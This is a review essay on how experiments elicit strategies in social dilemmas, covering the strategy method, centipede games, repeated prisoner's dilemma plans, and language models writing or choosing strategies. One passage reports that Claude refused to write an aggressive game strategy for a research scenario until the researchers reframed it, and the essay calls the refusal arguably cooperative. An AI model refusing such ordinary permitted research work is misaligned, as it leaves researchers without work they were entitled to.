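Most of these experiments had too few people to show that two methods give the same answers. *Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026), published in *Games and Economic Behavior*, reports an experiment with more than 8,000 participants on MTurk, Amazon's online work platform. The experiment used a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which one player moves first and the other responds, and a small ultimatum game. Each player chose between two options, and the instructions used neutral language.

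The experiment independently varied whether second movers answered by direct response or by the strategy method, and what participants were told about how first movers tend to behave. This design matches a plan that Chen and Roel (2019) entered in a public registry, *Strategy vs. Direct Response Method*. (This is Zhuoqiong Chen, not the Daniel Chen who works with Schonger.) Under the plan, some participants would read about an earlier experiment in which most first movers had been selfish, and others about one in which most had not. The plan called for 4,000 people, or 8,000 if the order of the two games affected choices. It assigned three times as many people to direct response as to the strategy method, because each second mover gives only one answer under direct response.

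The strategy method didn't appear to change how often second movers rewarded cooperation or rejected unfair offers. But under it, fewer of them cooperated with someone who had defected, and fewer rejected fair offers. The article interprets this as players making fewer mistakes.

Rejecting a fair offer is hard to explain except as a mistake. Both players lose the same amount of money, and the proposer has done nothing to deserve it. Rewarding defection is less clearly a mistake. In the ten-euro game, an altruist might deliberately give everything to a partner who gave nothing, because this raises the two players' combined earnings from 20 euros to 30. A selfish player would think this foolish, and so would someone who believes in matching what their partner gives.

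If the strategy method made people less altruistic, however, they should also have rewarded cooperation less often, and they didn't. General harshness doesn't fit either, since it wouldn't make anyone more willing to accept a fair offer. Carelessness is a single explanation that accounts quite well for both the answer that was too generous and the one that was too hostile.

It can also explain why the other answers stayed the same. Suppose a share q of people want to cooperate in some situation, and everybody picks the wrong option by accident with probability e. The share who are seen to cooperate is then

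q × (1 − e) + (1 − q) × e = q + e × (1 − 2q).

When q is close to zero, nearly every mistake adds to cooperation. When q is one half, mistakes in the two directions cancel. Here is what would happen if the strategy method cut the error rate from 10% to 4% (the numbers are invented):

| Share who want to cooperate | Observed with 10% errors | Observed with 4% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.0% | 8.6% |
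| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 70% | 66.0% | 68.4% |

The effect of fewer mistakes would therefore show up mainly where almost everyone wants to do the same thing, as when they respond to defectors or fair offers. If most people want to reward cooperation, the strategy method should lead them to do so slightly more often, but a rise of two percentage points would be hard to detect even with 8,000 people.

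An older experiment also suggests that answers in such games are fairly noisy. In a trust game by Fong and colleagues, included in Brandts and Charness's survey, second movers filled in their answers and could then pay a small fee to change the one that counted. Twelve of 80 did so. Six returned more than they had planned and six returned less, as one would expect if they were correcting slips.

The choices alone can't rule out another explanation. The strategy method shows the two cases side by side, so someone who would have cooperated after a defection may notice that they are about to treat a defector and a cooperator alike, and decide that this is wrong. That player has formed a new opinion by comparing the cases instead of correcting a mistake. Researchers could separate the explanations by checking whether the effect is concentrated among people who fail questions about the rules,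 or by letting people under direct response revise their choices without seeing the other case.

The mistakes explanation probably came after the results, because the registered hypotheses were about something else. Chen and Roel suspected that second movers have trouble thinking about each case separately, so someone who expects a selfish partner might answer uncooperatively in every row, including the row for a generous partner. They also considered the opposite possibility, that selfish people promise to reward cooperation to look good when the partner will almost certainly defect, because they are unlikely to have to keep the promise.

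The first of those theories implies that the strategy method should produce more cooperation with defectors when people expect generosity, and more rejections of fair offers when they expect selfishness. The experiment found fewer of both kinds of answer. If people did mix up the cases in this way, the effect was too small to outweigh whatever made the tables more orderly. Chen and Roel were also motivated by an impression that second movers reward kindness less under the strategy method, but the much larger sample didn't confirm it.

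These results favour the strategy method for measuring conditional cooperation. If live play adds accidental cooperation with defectors, it makes people look less conditional than they are. But both games had only two possible moves, and fewer slips don't imply better understanding. The experiments with computer partners showed that a player who wrongly believes matching is the most profitable choice can still fill in the table consistently.

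A player's resulting type can also change with the payoffs. Gächter, Lee and Sefton (2022), in *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, had people play eight versions of the game. They varied how much the second mover gained by defecting against a cooperator, and how much the first mover lost. Few second movers were conditional cooperators in all eight games, and most changed their strategy between games. An experimenter who compares elicitation methods therefore has to keep the payoffs the same, because a change in payoffs could also move people from one type to another.

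### Plans for a game with six turns

In every game so far where a player responds to a known move, they respond only once. When a player moves several times, the experimenter also has to decide what counts as a strategy. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, compared three methods in a game where two players take turns choosing to stop or continue. Stopping ends the game and gives the larger payoff to the player who stopped, while continuing passes the turn to the other player.

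Here are the payoffs in one of their games, before they rescaled them for the experiment:

| How the game ends | Player 1 earns | Player 2 earns |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops at stage 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Player 2 stops at stage 2 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Player 1 stops at stage 3 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Player 2 stops at stage 4 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Player 1 stops at stage 5 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Player 2 stops at stage 6 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
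| Nobody stops | 5.8 | 4.8 |

Both players do much better if they continue for a while. But at stage 6, player 2 earns 5.0 by stopping and 4.8 by continuing, so player 2 should stop. Player 1 can foresee this and should stop at stage 5, taking 4.2 instead of 4.0. The same reasoning applies at every earlier stage, so standard theory predicts that player 1 stops immediately. In practice, people usually continue for several stages.

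Under direct response, players decided only when their turn came. Under the reduced strategy method, each player chose one of four plans in advance: stop at the first turn, at the second, at the third, or never. Under the full strategy method, they marked "stop" or "continue" for each of their three turns, including turns they couldn't reach if they followed their own plan, which gives eight possible combinations. In standard theory, the three methods are equivalent.

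The 192 participants, at Caltech and the University of California, Irvine, played six such games under all three methods. Hu and colleagues paired the same people for each comparison and recorded the stage at which the game ended, counting 7 if nobody stopped. The average was 4.00 with reduced plans and 3.86 with both live moves and full plans. Games with reduced plans ended significantly later than games with live moves (p = 0.044) or full plans (p = 0.025), but the effect is small, about a seventh of one stage.

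### Why a shorter list might change the choice

Hu and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which players differ in how far ahead they think. The least sophisticated players choose at random. The others assume the other player is less sophisticated than they are. They work out that player's likely move, revise this view as the game goes on, and choose the best response.

The method matters because random players pick from whatever options they are given. In live play, a random player stops with probability one half at each turn. With full plans, four of the eight combinations begin with "stop", two have their first "stop" at the second turn, one at the third turn, and one has none. With reduced plans, each of the four options is equally likely. The chances are as follows:

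| Method | Stops at first turn | Second turn | Third turn | Never stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct response | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Full plans | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Reduced plans | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

A random player therefore continues longer with reduced plans. More sophisticated players expect this, so they continue longer too. The model predicts that games end later with reduced plans, and that full plans and live moves give the same results. The experiment found no significant differences that contradicted the first prediction, but one of the six games contradicted the second.

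The model predicted the size of the effect less well. Hu and colleagues had used a pilot study with 16 people to choose three games in which the effect should be large and three in which it should be small. But compared with live moves, reduced plans delayed the ending by 0.12 stages in the games chosen for a large effect and 0.17 in those chosen for a small one. They then added the assumption that everyone makes errors, but makes them less often when they would lose more. This version fits the data better than the original model and, when fitted to the pilot data, also picked out the games with the larger effects. That is encouraging, but they already knew the results when they tried it.

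The evidence about cooperation is weaker than the overall averages suggest. Live moves and reduced plans differed significantly in only two of the six games, and in both of those the players' combined payoff stayed constant, so continuing only shifted money between them. In the other four, continuing increased the combined payoff, as in the table above, but the difference wasn't significant in any single game.

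Live play also always came last, because it revealed how the other player behaved. By then, people had played twelve games without learning the results, and they then saw the outcome of each live game. That experience may have led them to stop earlier. The comparison between full and reduced plans avoids this problem because half of the sessions used each order, and there, too, games ended later with reduced plans.

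In an earlier experiment, García-Pola, Iriberri and Kovářík assigned each method to different people, so practice with one method couldn't affect play under the other. They also found that live games tended to end earlier. In their summaries of that experiment, Hu and colleagues count this effect in three of the four games, while Chen and Schonger count it in only two.

If Hu and colleagues are right, the distortion comes from shortening the list of strategies, not from answering in advance. With a contribution table, the player moves once and gives an answer for every case, so the table is a full plan and the model predicts the same answers as direct response. In a repeated game, the number of possible histories grows so quickly with each round that nobody can list an answer to all of them. So an experimenter who wants whole strategies has to offer people a shorter list or a simpler way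 to describe what they would do.

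## Full strategies from people in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

When two players can each cooperate or defect, a round has four possible outcomes, so there are 4 possible histories after one round, 16 after two and 64 after three. A player planning for every history would have to give 5 answers for a two-round game, 341 for five rounds and 349,525 for ten. In many experiments, the game continues after each round with a fixed probability, so players can't reason backwards from a known last round, and a complete list of answers would never end.

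To get around this, experimenters can offer players a menu of ready-made strategies, let them build a strategy from simple rules, or infer their strategies from their moves.

### Strategies that look alike

A player's strategy is hard to infer from their moves because very different strategies can produce the same moves. Always-cooperate and always-defect make the same move every round, whatever the other player does. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Grim trigger also starts by cooperating, but once either player has defected, it defects for the rest of the game.

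Suppose the partner cooperates (C) in every round except the third, when they defect (D):

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | C | C | D | C | C |
| Always-cooperate | C | C | C | C | C |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | C | D | C |
| Grim trigger | C | C | C | D | D |
| Always-defect | D | D | D | D | D |

Round 4 separates always-cooperate from the two strategies that punish, and round 5 separates those two from each other. If the partner had never defected, all three would have cooperated in every round. An observer could then rule out always-defect, but couldn't tell whether the player would have forgiven every defection or never forgiven even one.

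When several strategies fit such moves equally well, people seem to lean towards inferring one that punishes, as participants tended to do in the experiments in *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data in a Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

### Five questions and a binding plan

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked people for their strategies directly. In their game, mutual defection earned each player 25 points. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 50, and the cooperator earned 12. Mutual cooperation earned each player 32 points in some groups and 48 in others, and the chance of another round was 1/2, 3/4 or 9/10.

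People first played for about 20 minutes, choosing each move themselves and getting a new partner for each game. They then wrote a plan by answering five questions: what to do in round 1, and what to do after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. For another 20 minutes they still chose every move themselves, and the plan had no effect. After each game they saw what the plan would have done and could change it. Finally, the plan determined all their moves in about 15 games, and they could no longer change it. Points in these games were worth as much as in the earlier ones, so people could lose money by planning carelessly.

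Like Selten's original strategy method, and unlike most contribution tables, this gave people practice before they committed themselves.

The five questions allow 32 different plans, including the four strategies above. Grim trigger becomes "cooperate only if we both cooperated last time", which is equivalent unless the player departs from the plan by mistake. Tit-for-tat and grim then differ only in what to do after a round in which the player defected and the partner cooperated, so the two plans play the same way until somebody defects.

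These are the shares of people whose last plan was exactly one of the three most common strategies:

| Chance of another round | Points for mutual cooperation | Always-defect | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | 58% | 6% | 6% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 32% | 13% | 36% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 41% | 11% | 5% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 9% | 33% | 39% |
| 9/10 | 32 | 14% | 42% | 12% |

Together, the three strategies account for 176 of the 246 people, or 72%. Only eight people chose always-cooperate, while 22 chose a suspicious version of tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

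The incentives explain much of the variation. When mutual cooperation earns 32 points, a player who defects on a grim partner gains 18 points once and then loses 7 in every later round. With a 1/2 chance of continuing, there is one later round on average, so defecting is profitable. With a 3/4 chance, there are three later rounds on average, and the total loss of 21 points is barely more than the gain. With a 9/10 chance, there are nine, and the loss is 63. When mutual cooperation earns 48 points, defecting gains only 2 points and loses 23 in each later round, so players can sustain cooperation even in a short game.

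A written plan can also look more cooperative than the play it produces. Seventeen people gave plans that included some cooperation but would lead them to defect in every round of any real game. The most common such plan was to defect first and cooperate only after a round of mutual cooperation, which can never happen because the player would have to cooperate first.

### Whether writing a plan changed cooperation

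Asking people for a plan might change how they play, for example by making them think harder about retaliation. Dal Bó and Fréchette checked for this by comparing their results with data from their 2011 experiment, in which people played without writing plans. In the four versions of the game they could compare, the estimated effect of planning on overall cooperation ranged from a fall of 3.7 percentage points to a rise of 4.3, and none of the effects was statistically significant.

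In the new data alone, all four estimates were positive, from 2.7 to 10.0 points, and one (6.7 points) was significant. People who wrote plans also had more practice by then, so the effect of writing a plan is hard to separate from the effect of practice.

There is no sign of a large effect, but when mutual cooperation earned 48 points, the standard errors were around 6 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change of 10 points. The comparison also tests only whether planning alters live play, not whether people's plans match their live play, which matters for how well researchers can infer strategies from moves.

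### Inferring strategies from moves

The usual method of inference begins with a list of candidate strategies. Researchers assume that each player follows one of them but makes the wrong move with some probability e. If a player's moves agree with a strategy m times and disagree n times, the probability of seeing those moves under that strategy is

(1 − e)^m × e^n.

Suppose e is 10%, and a player who faced the partner in the first table chose C, C, C, D, C. Tit-for-tat matches all five moves, so the probability of those moves under tit-for-tat is 0.9^5, or 59%. Always-cooperate and grim each fail to match one move, which gives 6.6%. Always-defect fails to match four, which gives less than 0.01%. The player is very probably using tit-for-tat.

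The researchers then multiply each of these probabilities by that strategy's share of the population and add the results to get the overall probability of the player's moves. The shares and the error rate are unknown, so a computer searches for the values that make all the players' moves together as probable as possible. The shares it finds are estimates of how common each strategy is.

If a player and partner both cooperated in all five rounds, always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim would all score 59%. Data from such players can't show how the cooperative share divides among the three strategies, so the division depends entirely on people who experienced a defection.

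Dal Bó and Fréchette could check the method because they had both plans and moves from the same people. Here are two of their comparisons, which use restricted samples, so the elicited shares differ somewhat from those above.

| | 3/4 chance, 48 points: elicited | Estimated | 9/10 chance, 32 points: elicited | Estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 9% | 17% | 2% | 9% |
| Tit-for-tat | 36% | 13% | 50% | 50% |
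| Grim trigger | 41% | 56% | 22% | 11% |
| Suspicious tit-for-tat | – | – | 7% | 7% |
| Always-defect | 14% | 15% | 18% | 23% |

Dal Bó and Fréchette concluded that the method works fairly well, but in the first comparison it found only about a third of the tit-for-tat players. Its estimate for always-defect was almost exactly right, and the errors were all in how it divided the other players among strategies. One would expect such errors, because people in that version cooperated in 77% of rounds while they were writing plans, and so rarely saw how others reacted to a defection.

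Plans and moves may also agree more here than they would elsewhere, because after every game these players saw where their plan differed from their play and could correct either one.

### Menus and home-made rules

Players can't use the five questions to describe a strategy that depends on more than the previous round, such as defecting only after two defections in a row. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore gave other groups a menu that included such strategies, though anyone could answer the five questions instead. Of the 126 people in the four versions with reported results, about three-quarters used the menu. Roughly one in ten picked a strategy that they couldn't have described with the five questions, while 97 (77%) ended up with always-defect, tit-for-tat or grim.

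The menu may have changed which of the three strategies people picked. In the game with a 9/10 chance of continuing, 42% chose tit-for-tat when they had only the five questions, and 24% did when they also had the menu. The share choosing grim was 12% without the menu and 21% with it. With 50 people in one group and 34 in the other, these differences could be due to chance, but they are a reason not to assume that the exact split holds in the population.

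Romero and Rosokha (2018), in *Constructing strategies in the indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, let people build strategies from scratch. A player writes rules of the form "if the last rounds went like this, do that", which can cover as many past rounds as the player likes. If several rules fit, the longest one applies. A rule for the first round and a default rule ensure that the strategy always specifies a move. Tit-for-tat takes four rules: cooperate first, cooperate by default, defect after being the only cooperator, and defect after mutual defection.

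The chance of another round was 95%, so games lasted 20 rounds on average. As in the 2019 experiment, people first played normally, then built strategies they could override, and finally had to let the strategies play for them. Romero and Rosokha found that building strategies didn't significantly change cooperation.

Most of the strategies behaved much like tit-for-tat, grim or always-defect, but many contained an extra rule that made the player defect after several rounds of mutual cooperation. Suppose a tit-for-tat player adds a rule to defect after five rounds of mutual cooperation, and meets an ordinary tit-for-tat player. Both cooperate for five rounds, and the first player defects in round 6. In round 7 the partner copies that defection while the first player goes back to cooperating. They take turns defecting from then on, so using the rule once ends mutual cooperation for good.

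Rules like this help explain why cooperation fell over the course of a game in this experiment, but the usual inference method can barely detect them. The player in the example matches tit-for-tat in every round except the sixth, so the method would count that defection as an error, even though the player planned it, perhaps to find out whether the partner would retaliate. Romero and Rosokha's simulations confirmed that such rules can lower cooperation without changing the estimated strategies.

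In a later experiment, reported in *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Romero and Rosokha (2023) let people build strategies that leave some choices to chance. In the main version, rules could depend only on the previous round, but people used a slider to set each rule's probability of cooperating, for example at 70%. With 101 slider positions for each of five situations, people could build over 10 billion different strategies. Even so, about 30% built exactly tit-for-tat, grim or always-defect, and another 25% came close to one of these.

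More than half of the strategies were partly random, though people moved towards the three definite ones as they gained experience. The slider may have encouraged some of this randomness. When Romero and Rosokha allowed longer rules in extra sessions, people used fewer partly random one-round strategies and more definite strategies that looked further back. Some people may therefore have chosen "cooperate 70% of the time" in place of a condition they couldn't enter in the interface.

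This experiment also showed how much the inferred strategies depend on the list of candidates. In two earlier analyses of data from the same group of players, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber estimated that 55% played tit-for-tat, while Breitmoser estimated that 90% used "semi-grim" strategies. These cooperate after mutual cooperation, defect after mutual defection, and cooperate with one fixed probability after any other outcome. When Romero and Rosokha applied Breitmoser's candidates to their own data, semi-grim appeared to be one of the most popular strategies, although nobody in the experiment had built it. The method had apparently combined players who randomised in other ways and classified them as semi-grim.

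A menu of strategies is easier to explain and analyse than free rule building, and choosing from it is more like choosing a move, but players can also see from it which strategies the experimenter thinks are sensible. Building rules takes more understanding. Of the 158 people who came to the main sessions of the slider experiment, 34 failed a quiz about the instructions, and only those who passed were matched with each other. Nearly half of those who failed had gone to high school outside the United States, so language may have been part of the problem. The strategies in the results therefore come from people who found the interface relatively easy.

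### Rules that players announce in chat

People sometimes describe their strategies without an experimenter asking. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with an 80% chance of another round. Most knowingly played against GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI. One group of these players couldn't chat, another could chat before each game, and a third could chat before every round. A fourth group had human partners and chatted with them before every round.

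Chat before the game raised people's cooperation with the model from 49% to 84%, and chat before every round made almost no further difference. From the moves of people who could chat every round, Anwar and Georgalos estimated that 40% played tit-for-tat with human partners and 0% with the model, while 15% always cooperated with human partners and 40% with the model. They describe this as reciprocity towards humans and unconditional cooperation with the model.

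But as Anwar and Georgalos warn, only 16% of the rounds with the model came after a defection, so the data provide little evidence of how people would have responded to one. The difference in always-cooperate is also not quite significant (p = 0.062), and the two groups played in different laboratories.

They wrote a program that looks for strategies in the chat messages, then compared each message with the speaker's next move. A message counts as tit-for-tat if, for example, the speaker promises to cooperate and says they will defect in the round after the partner defects. The speaker's next move followed the rule in 95.9% of cases for tit-for-tat messages sent before a game. When players chatted before every round, those who threatened punishment carried it out in only 50% of the cases in which the partner had just defected.

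The abstract presents these results as evidence that participants keep their promises but often don't carry out their threats. However, both figures combine people's messages with the model's, and the model wrote nearly all of them. These counts follow from the percentages in the appendix:

| | Messages by GPT-5.2 | Messages by people |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat rules before a game | 250 | 18 |
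| Punishment threats in chat before every round | 544 | 14 |

The figures therefore mainly measure whether GPT-5.2 follows its own announcements. Other researchers have tested this more directly by having models write out whole strategies.

Even for the model, the 95.9% is weak evidence. The next move after a pre-game message is the first move of the game, where tit-for-tat always cooperates, so the check only shows that the speaker cooperated in round 1. Speakers did so after 94.4% of all pre-game messages, whether or not the messages contained a rule. Anwar and Georgalos also compared the tit-for-tat messages with every round of the game that followed, and 95.8% of the moves matched. This is a better test, but only about one round in six in this group came after a defection, and in the other rounds tit-for-tat and always-cooperate predict the same move.

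The figure for threats, by contrast, may make speakers look less reliable than they were. The partner defected first, the speaker then wrote the threat, and the program checked the speaker's next move. A speaker who wrote "I'll cooperate now, but if you defect again, so will I" and then cooperated would have kept their word, but the program could count this as an empty threat. The count of 108 cases also depends on the coding. In a small sample that Anwar and Georgalos read themselves, speakers carried out 14 of 23 threats, while the program counted 9 of 19 in the same sample.

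People rarely stated a conditional rule. Before a game with the model, 21% of their messages contained a rule of any kind. In the chat between humans, where the median message was two words long, only 3% did, and almost all of those were promises to cooperate unconditionally. None of the 932 messages expressed tit-for-tat, although, judging by their moves, an estimated 40% of those players used it. Some may have followed the rule without mentioning it, or without ever having put it into words, even to themselves.

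## Strategies written by language models and their turn-by-turn play

People rarely volunteer a conditional rule, but a language model will write out a complete strategy when asked. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked models for strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma instead of individual moves, partly because earlier research had found that models choosing one move at a time missed simple patterns, such as an opponent that copied the model's previous move. If that finding is right, the same models should play differently from the strategies they write. Willis and colleagues didn't test this, because their models never played the game themselves.

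### From words to programs

The two models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024 and long since followed by newer models. In each round, the players earned 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 point each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 points and the cooperator earned none.

Each prompt asked for an aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategy written in ordinary language. GPT-4o then turned every strategy into a Python program that reads the history of the game and returns a move. The programs played each other in matches of 1,000 rounds. Some matches included noise, which gave each move a 10% chance of being switched to the opposite one.

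Willis and colleagues used three styles of prompt. In "Default", they explained the game and asked the model for a strategy. In "Refine", they also had the model criticise and rewrite its strategy. In "Prose", they described a real-world situation with the same incentives, such as a trade negotiation, and avoided the language of game theory. The model wrote a general plan for that situation and then adapted it to the game. The researchers collected 25 strategies for every combination of model, prompt style and attitude.

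The models seemed to recognise the game's structure despite the Prose disguise, and they wrote game-theoretic strategies. One of the original scenarios was about academics who could share their findings with a colleague or hide them, and Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for it. Willis and colleagues stopped the refusals by moving the scenario to commercial engineering. The results don't count these refusals, though refusing to be aggressive is arguably more cooperative than any strategy in the data.

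### What changed with the prompt

Under the Default prompt, the cooperative and neutral programs cooperated with each other in almost every round. Most of them started by cooperating and then played roughly tit-for-tat. The aggressive programs usually started by defecting. These are the average points per round when aggressive and cooperative programs met:

| Model and prompt | Aggressive program earns | Its cooperative opponent earns | Two cooperative programs earn |
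|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Default | 2.09 | 1.55 | 3.00 |
| GPT-4o, Refine | 2.57 | 2.53 | 2.99 |
| GPT-4o, Prose | 2.29 | 2.08 | 2.82 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Default | 1.42 | 1.41 | 2.99 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Refine | 2.18 | 2.10 | 2.86 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Prose | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.64 |

In every row, the aggressive program earns a little more than its opponent, but both earn less than two cooperative programs do. Refining helped the aggressive programs most, and Willis and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous because it makes aggression more viable. But they also explain that the refined programs did better by cooperating more. With GPT-4o, for example, refining raised the opponent's earnings from 1.55 to 2.53.

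Noise reduced what Claude's cooperative programs earned against each other from 2.99 points to 2.07 under the Default prompt, but only from 2.64 to 2.51 under the Prose prompt. Between tit-for-tat players, one accidental defection can end mutual cooperation. The strategies written under the Prose prompt, which began as plans for a negotiation, seem to have been more forgiving.

Willis and colleagues simulated populations of 12 players to see which attitude would spread. Everyone played everyone else, drawing a new program with their attitude for each match. The simulation then copied one player, chosen at random but favoring high scorers, and replaced a randomly chosen player with the copy. This continued until all 12 had the same attitude. If attitude made no difference to earnings, each attitude's chance of taking over would equal its starting share.

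With four players of each attitude and the Default prompt, the aggressive attitude took over in 14% of simulations for GPT-4o and 4% for Claude, well below the 33% expected by chance. When eight of the 12 players started out aggressive, it took over in 66% of simulations for GPT-4o, about the rate expected by chance, and 36% for Claude. GPT-4o's aggressive programs took over more often than Claude's because they scored more against each other (1.81 points) than cooperative programs scored against them (1.55), which gave them an advantage when most players were aggressive.

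### Four newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 Mini and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and ran 500 simulations per condition instead of 100. Here are the results for the Default prompt, with the two older models for comparison:

| Model | How often aggressive programs cooperate with cooperative ones | Aggressive takeovers, equal start | Aggressive takeovers, aggressive majority | The same majority, with noise |
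|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 14% | 66% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15% | 4% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30% | 2% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 2% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 14% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 3% | 2% | 22% | 52% |
| *Expected by chance* | – | 33% | 67% | 67% |

Across all three prompt styles, the newer models' aggressive programs took over in 2% to 27% of simulations with an equal start and no noise. This low share is better evidence that the strategies favour cooperation than the result Zúñiga Bolívar emphasises, that the cooperative attitude won most often in ten of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. Cooperative and neutral programs often behave almost identically, and which of them takes over is then largely luck. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the Default prompt, for example, neutral beat cooperative by four simulations out of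 500.

This advantage mostly disappears when aggressive players start in the majority and moves are noisy. Aggressive players then took over in 52% to 77% of simulations. Zúñiga Bolívar counts two combinations of model and prompt above the 67% expected by chance, but the results include a third, Gemini 3.1 Pro with the Prose prompt, at 70%. Refining also made takeovers from an aggressive majority more common for all four models, even without noise. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, takeovers rose from 12% to 59%.

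The conclusion that the provider is the strongest correlate of the outcome deserves some caution. The two Google models differed considerably from each other, and under the Default prompt with an equal start, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only model that differed significantly from the rest. The protocol also wasn't identical to that of Willis and colleagues, although the abstract describes it as identical. Zúñiga Bolívar had each model turn its own strategies into code, whereas Willis and colleagues had used GPT-4o for all of them. A difference in how the models coded their strategies could therefore look like a difference in willingness to cooperate.

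All 500 runs in a condition drew on the same 25 programs per attitude, so they give a precise estimate of how those programs fare, but don't show whether another 25 from the same model would do as well. Zúñiga Bolívar acknowledges this limitation, which more simulations can't fix. The trend across model generations is also unsettled, because a larger 2026 study by Willis and others, which Zúñiga Bolívar mentions, used hundreds of agents and found that newer models made collective outcomes worse.

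### What a written strategy measures

The aggressive programs defect because the models were asked for aggression, so the programs' cooperation rates show how each model interprets that word. The interpretations vary widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive programs cooperated with cooperative ones in 63% of rounds, while GPT-5.4 Mini's did so in under 3%. The neutral programs are closer to a model's own stated policy, and they mostly cooperate. Willis and colleagues suggest either that the models lean towards cooperation even when asked to be neutral, or that they have trouble telling neutral from cooperative in this game.

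Turning a written strategy into code means settling details the text leaves open. If a model writes "punish repeated exploitation, but remain open to reconciliation", the coder has to decide how many defections count as repeated, how long the punishment lasts and what would end it. Punishing two defections for one round makes a fairly forgiving program, while punishing them for 50 rounds comes close to grim trigger. Willis and colleagues also fixed some bugs by hand when they thought the intention was clear. They checked that aggressive programs defected more on average, but this can't show whether each program matches its text.

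The program follows its rule in all 1,000 rounds. A model that chooses each move can change strategy, lose track of earlier moves or defect near the end for a short-term gain. Noise switches moves at random, so it doesn't reproduce these deviations, which might occur mainly after the other player defects or when the model could gain by defecting. The models also wrote their strategies without having played the game, unlike the participants in Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment.

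### Models that choose each move

*Nicer Than Humans* (2024) was an early attempt to describe live play in terms of strategies. It compared a model's moves with those that tit-for-tat, grim trigger and similar rules would have made against the same opponent.

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) reports a larger tournament in which models chose moves against 240 classical strategies. Games either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round, and each pairing played 20 times. The payoffs were the same as in the study by Willis and colleagues. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models did at least as well as the best classical strategies and were quick to cooperate, retaliate and forgive.

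It is hard to know how much weight to give Singh and colleagues' claim that the models were unusually nice. They don't name the models, and their table of cooperation, forgiveness and retaliation covers only classical strategies. They also emphasise how often the models won. If winning means outscoring the opponent, a player wins only by exploiting the opponent in more rounds than the opponent exploits it, which is why tit-for-tat never wins a match. Frequent wins therefore fit poorly with the claim.

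The comparison with people is worse. It used only ten human players, and the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether people or models adapted faster when an opponent changed strategy. The table also lists an average payoff of 4.25 for the models against fixed opponents, with cooperation in 81.4% of their moves. If this payoff is an average per round, it is impossible, because even against opponents who always cooperated, the models could have earned at most 0.814 × 3 + 0.186 × 5 = 3.37.

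### Strategies inferred from ten rounds

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, inferred language models' strategies from ten-round games. They trained a classifier on artificial games in which players followed one of four rules: always-cooperate, always-defect, tit-for-tat, or win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a good outcome and switches after a bad one. They applied the classifier to the models' games and kept only classifications with more than 90% confidence.

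By this method, Claude 3.5 Sonnet most resembled always-cooperate (31.7%) and win-stay-lose-shift (29.6%). GPT-4o most resembled win-stay-lose-shift (34.1%), and always-defect accounted for only 10.2%. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, win-stay-lose-shift accounted for 46.5% in the results, but according to the conclusion the model frequently defaults to always-defect. The paper is also inconsistent about which prompt language produced the most defection, which is Arabic in the main text and English in the appendix.

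*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, is much more careful. The team ran 10,000 ten-round games in which each of five newer models played against a copy of itself. The games were in five languages and at ten payoff scales, set by multiplying every payoff by a constant between 0.01 and 1,000. This scaling leaves the incentives unchanged, so a player who cares only about the payoffs should play the same way at every scale.

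They also checked how often the games matched a rule exactly. At all but the two smallest scales, only 3.5% of Claude Haiku 4.5's games fitted exactly one of the four rules, compared with 53.6% of Qwen3's. About 95% of the tit-for-tat labels and 97% of the win-stay-lose-shift labels were the classifier's best guess about games that fitted none of the rules. Han and colleagues therefore take a label to mean only that a game resembles a rule, and the percentages in the 2025 study should probably be read the same way.

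Cooperation changed with the payoff scale for every model. Han and colleagues also told each player either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish", with odd results. The last two columns show how many percentage points more the models cooperated with the cooperative instruction than with the selfish one:

| Model | Lowest and highest cooperation across scales | Cooperative minus selfish, scales up to 0.1 | Cooperative minus selfish, larger scales |
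|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% to 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% to 68% | −14 | +2 |
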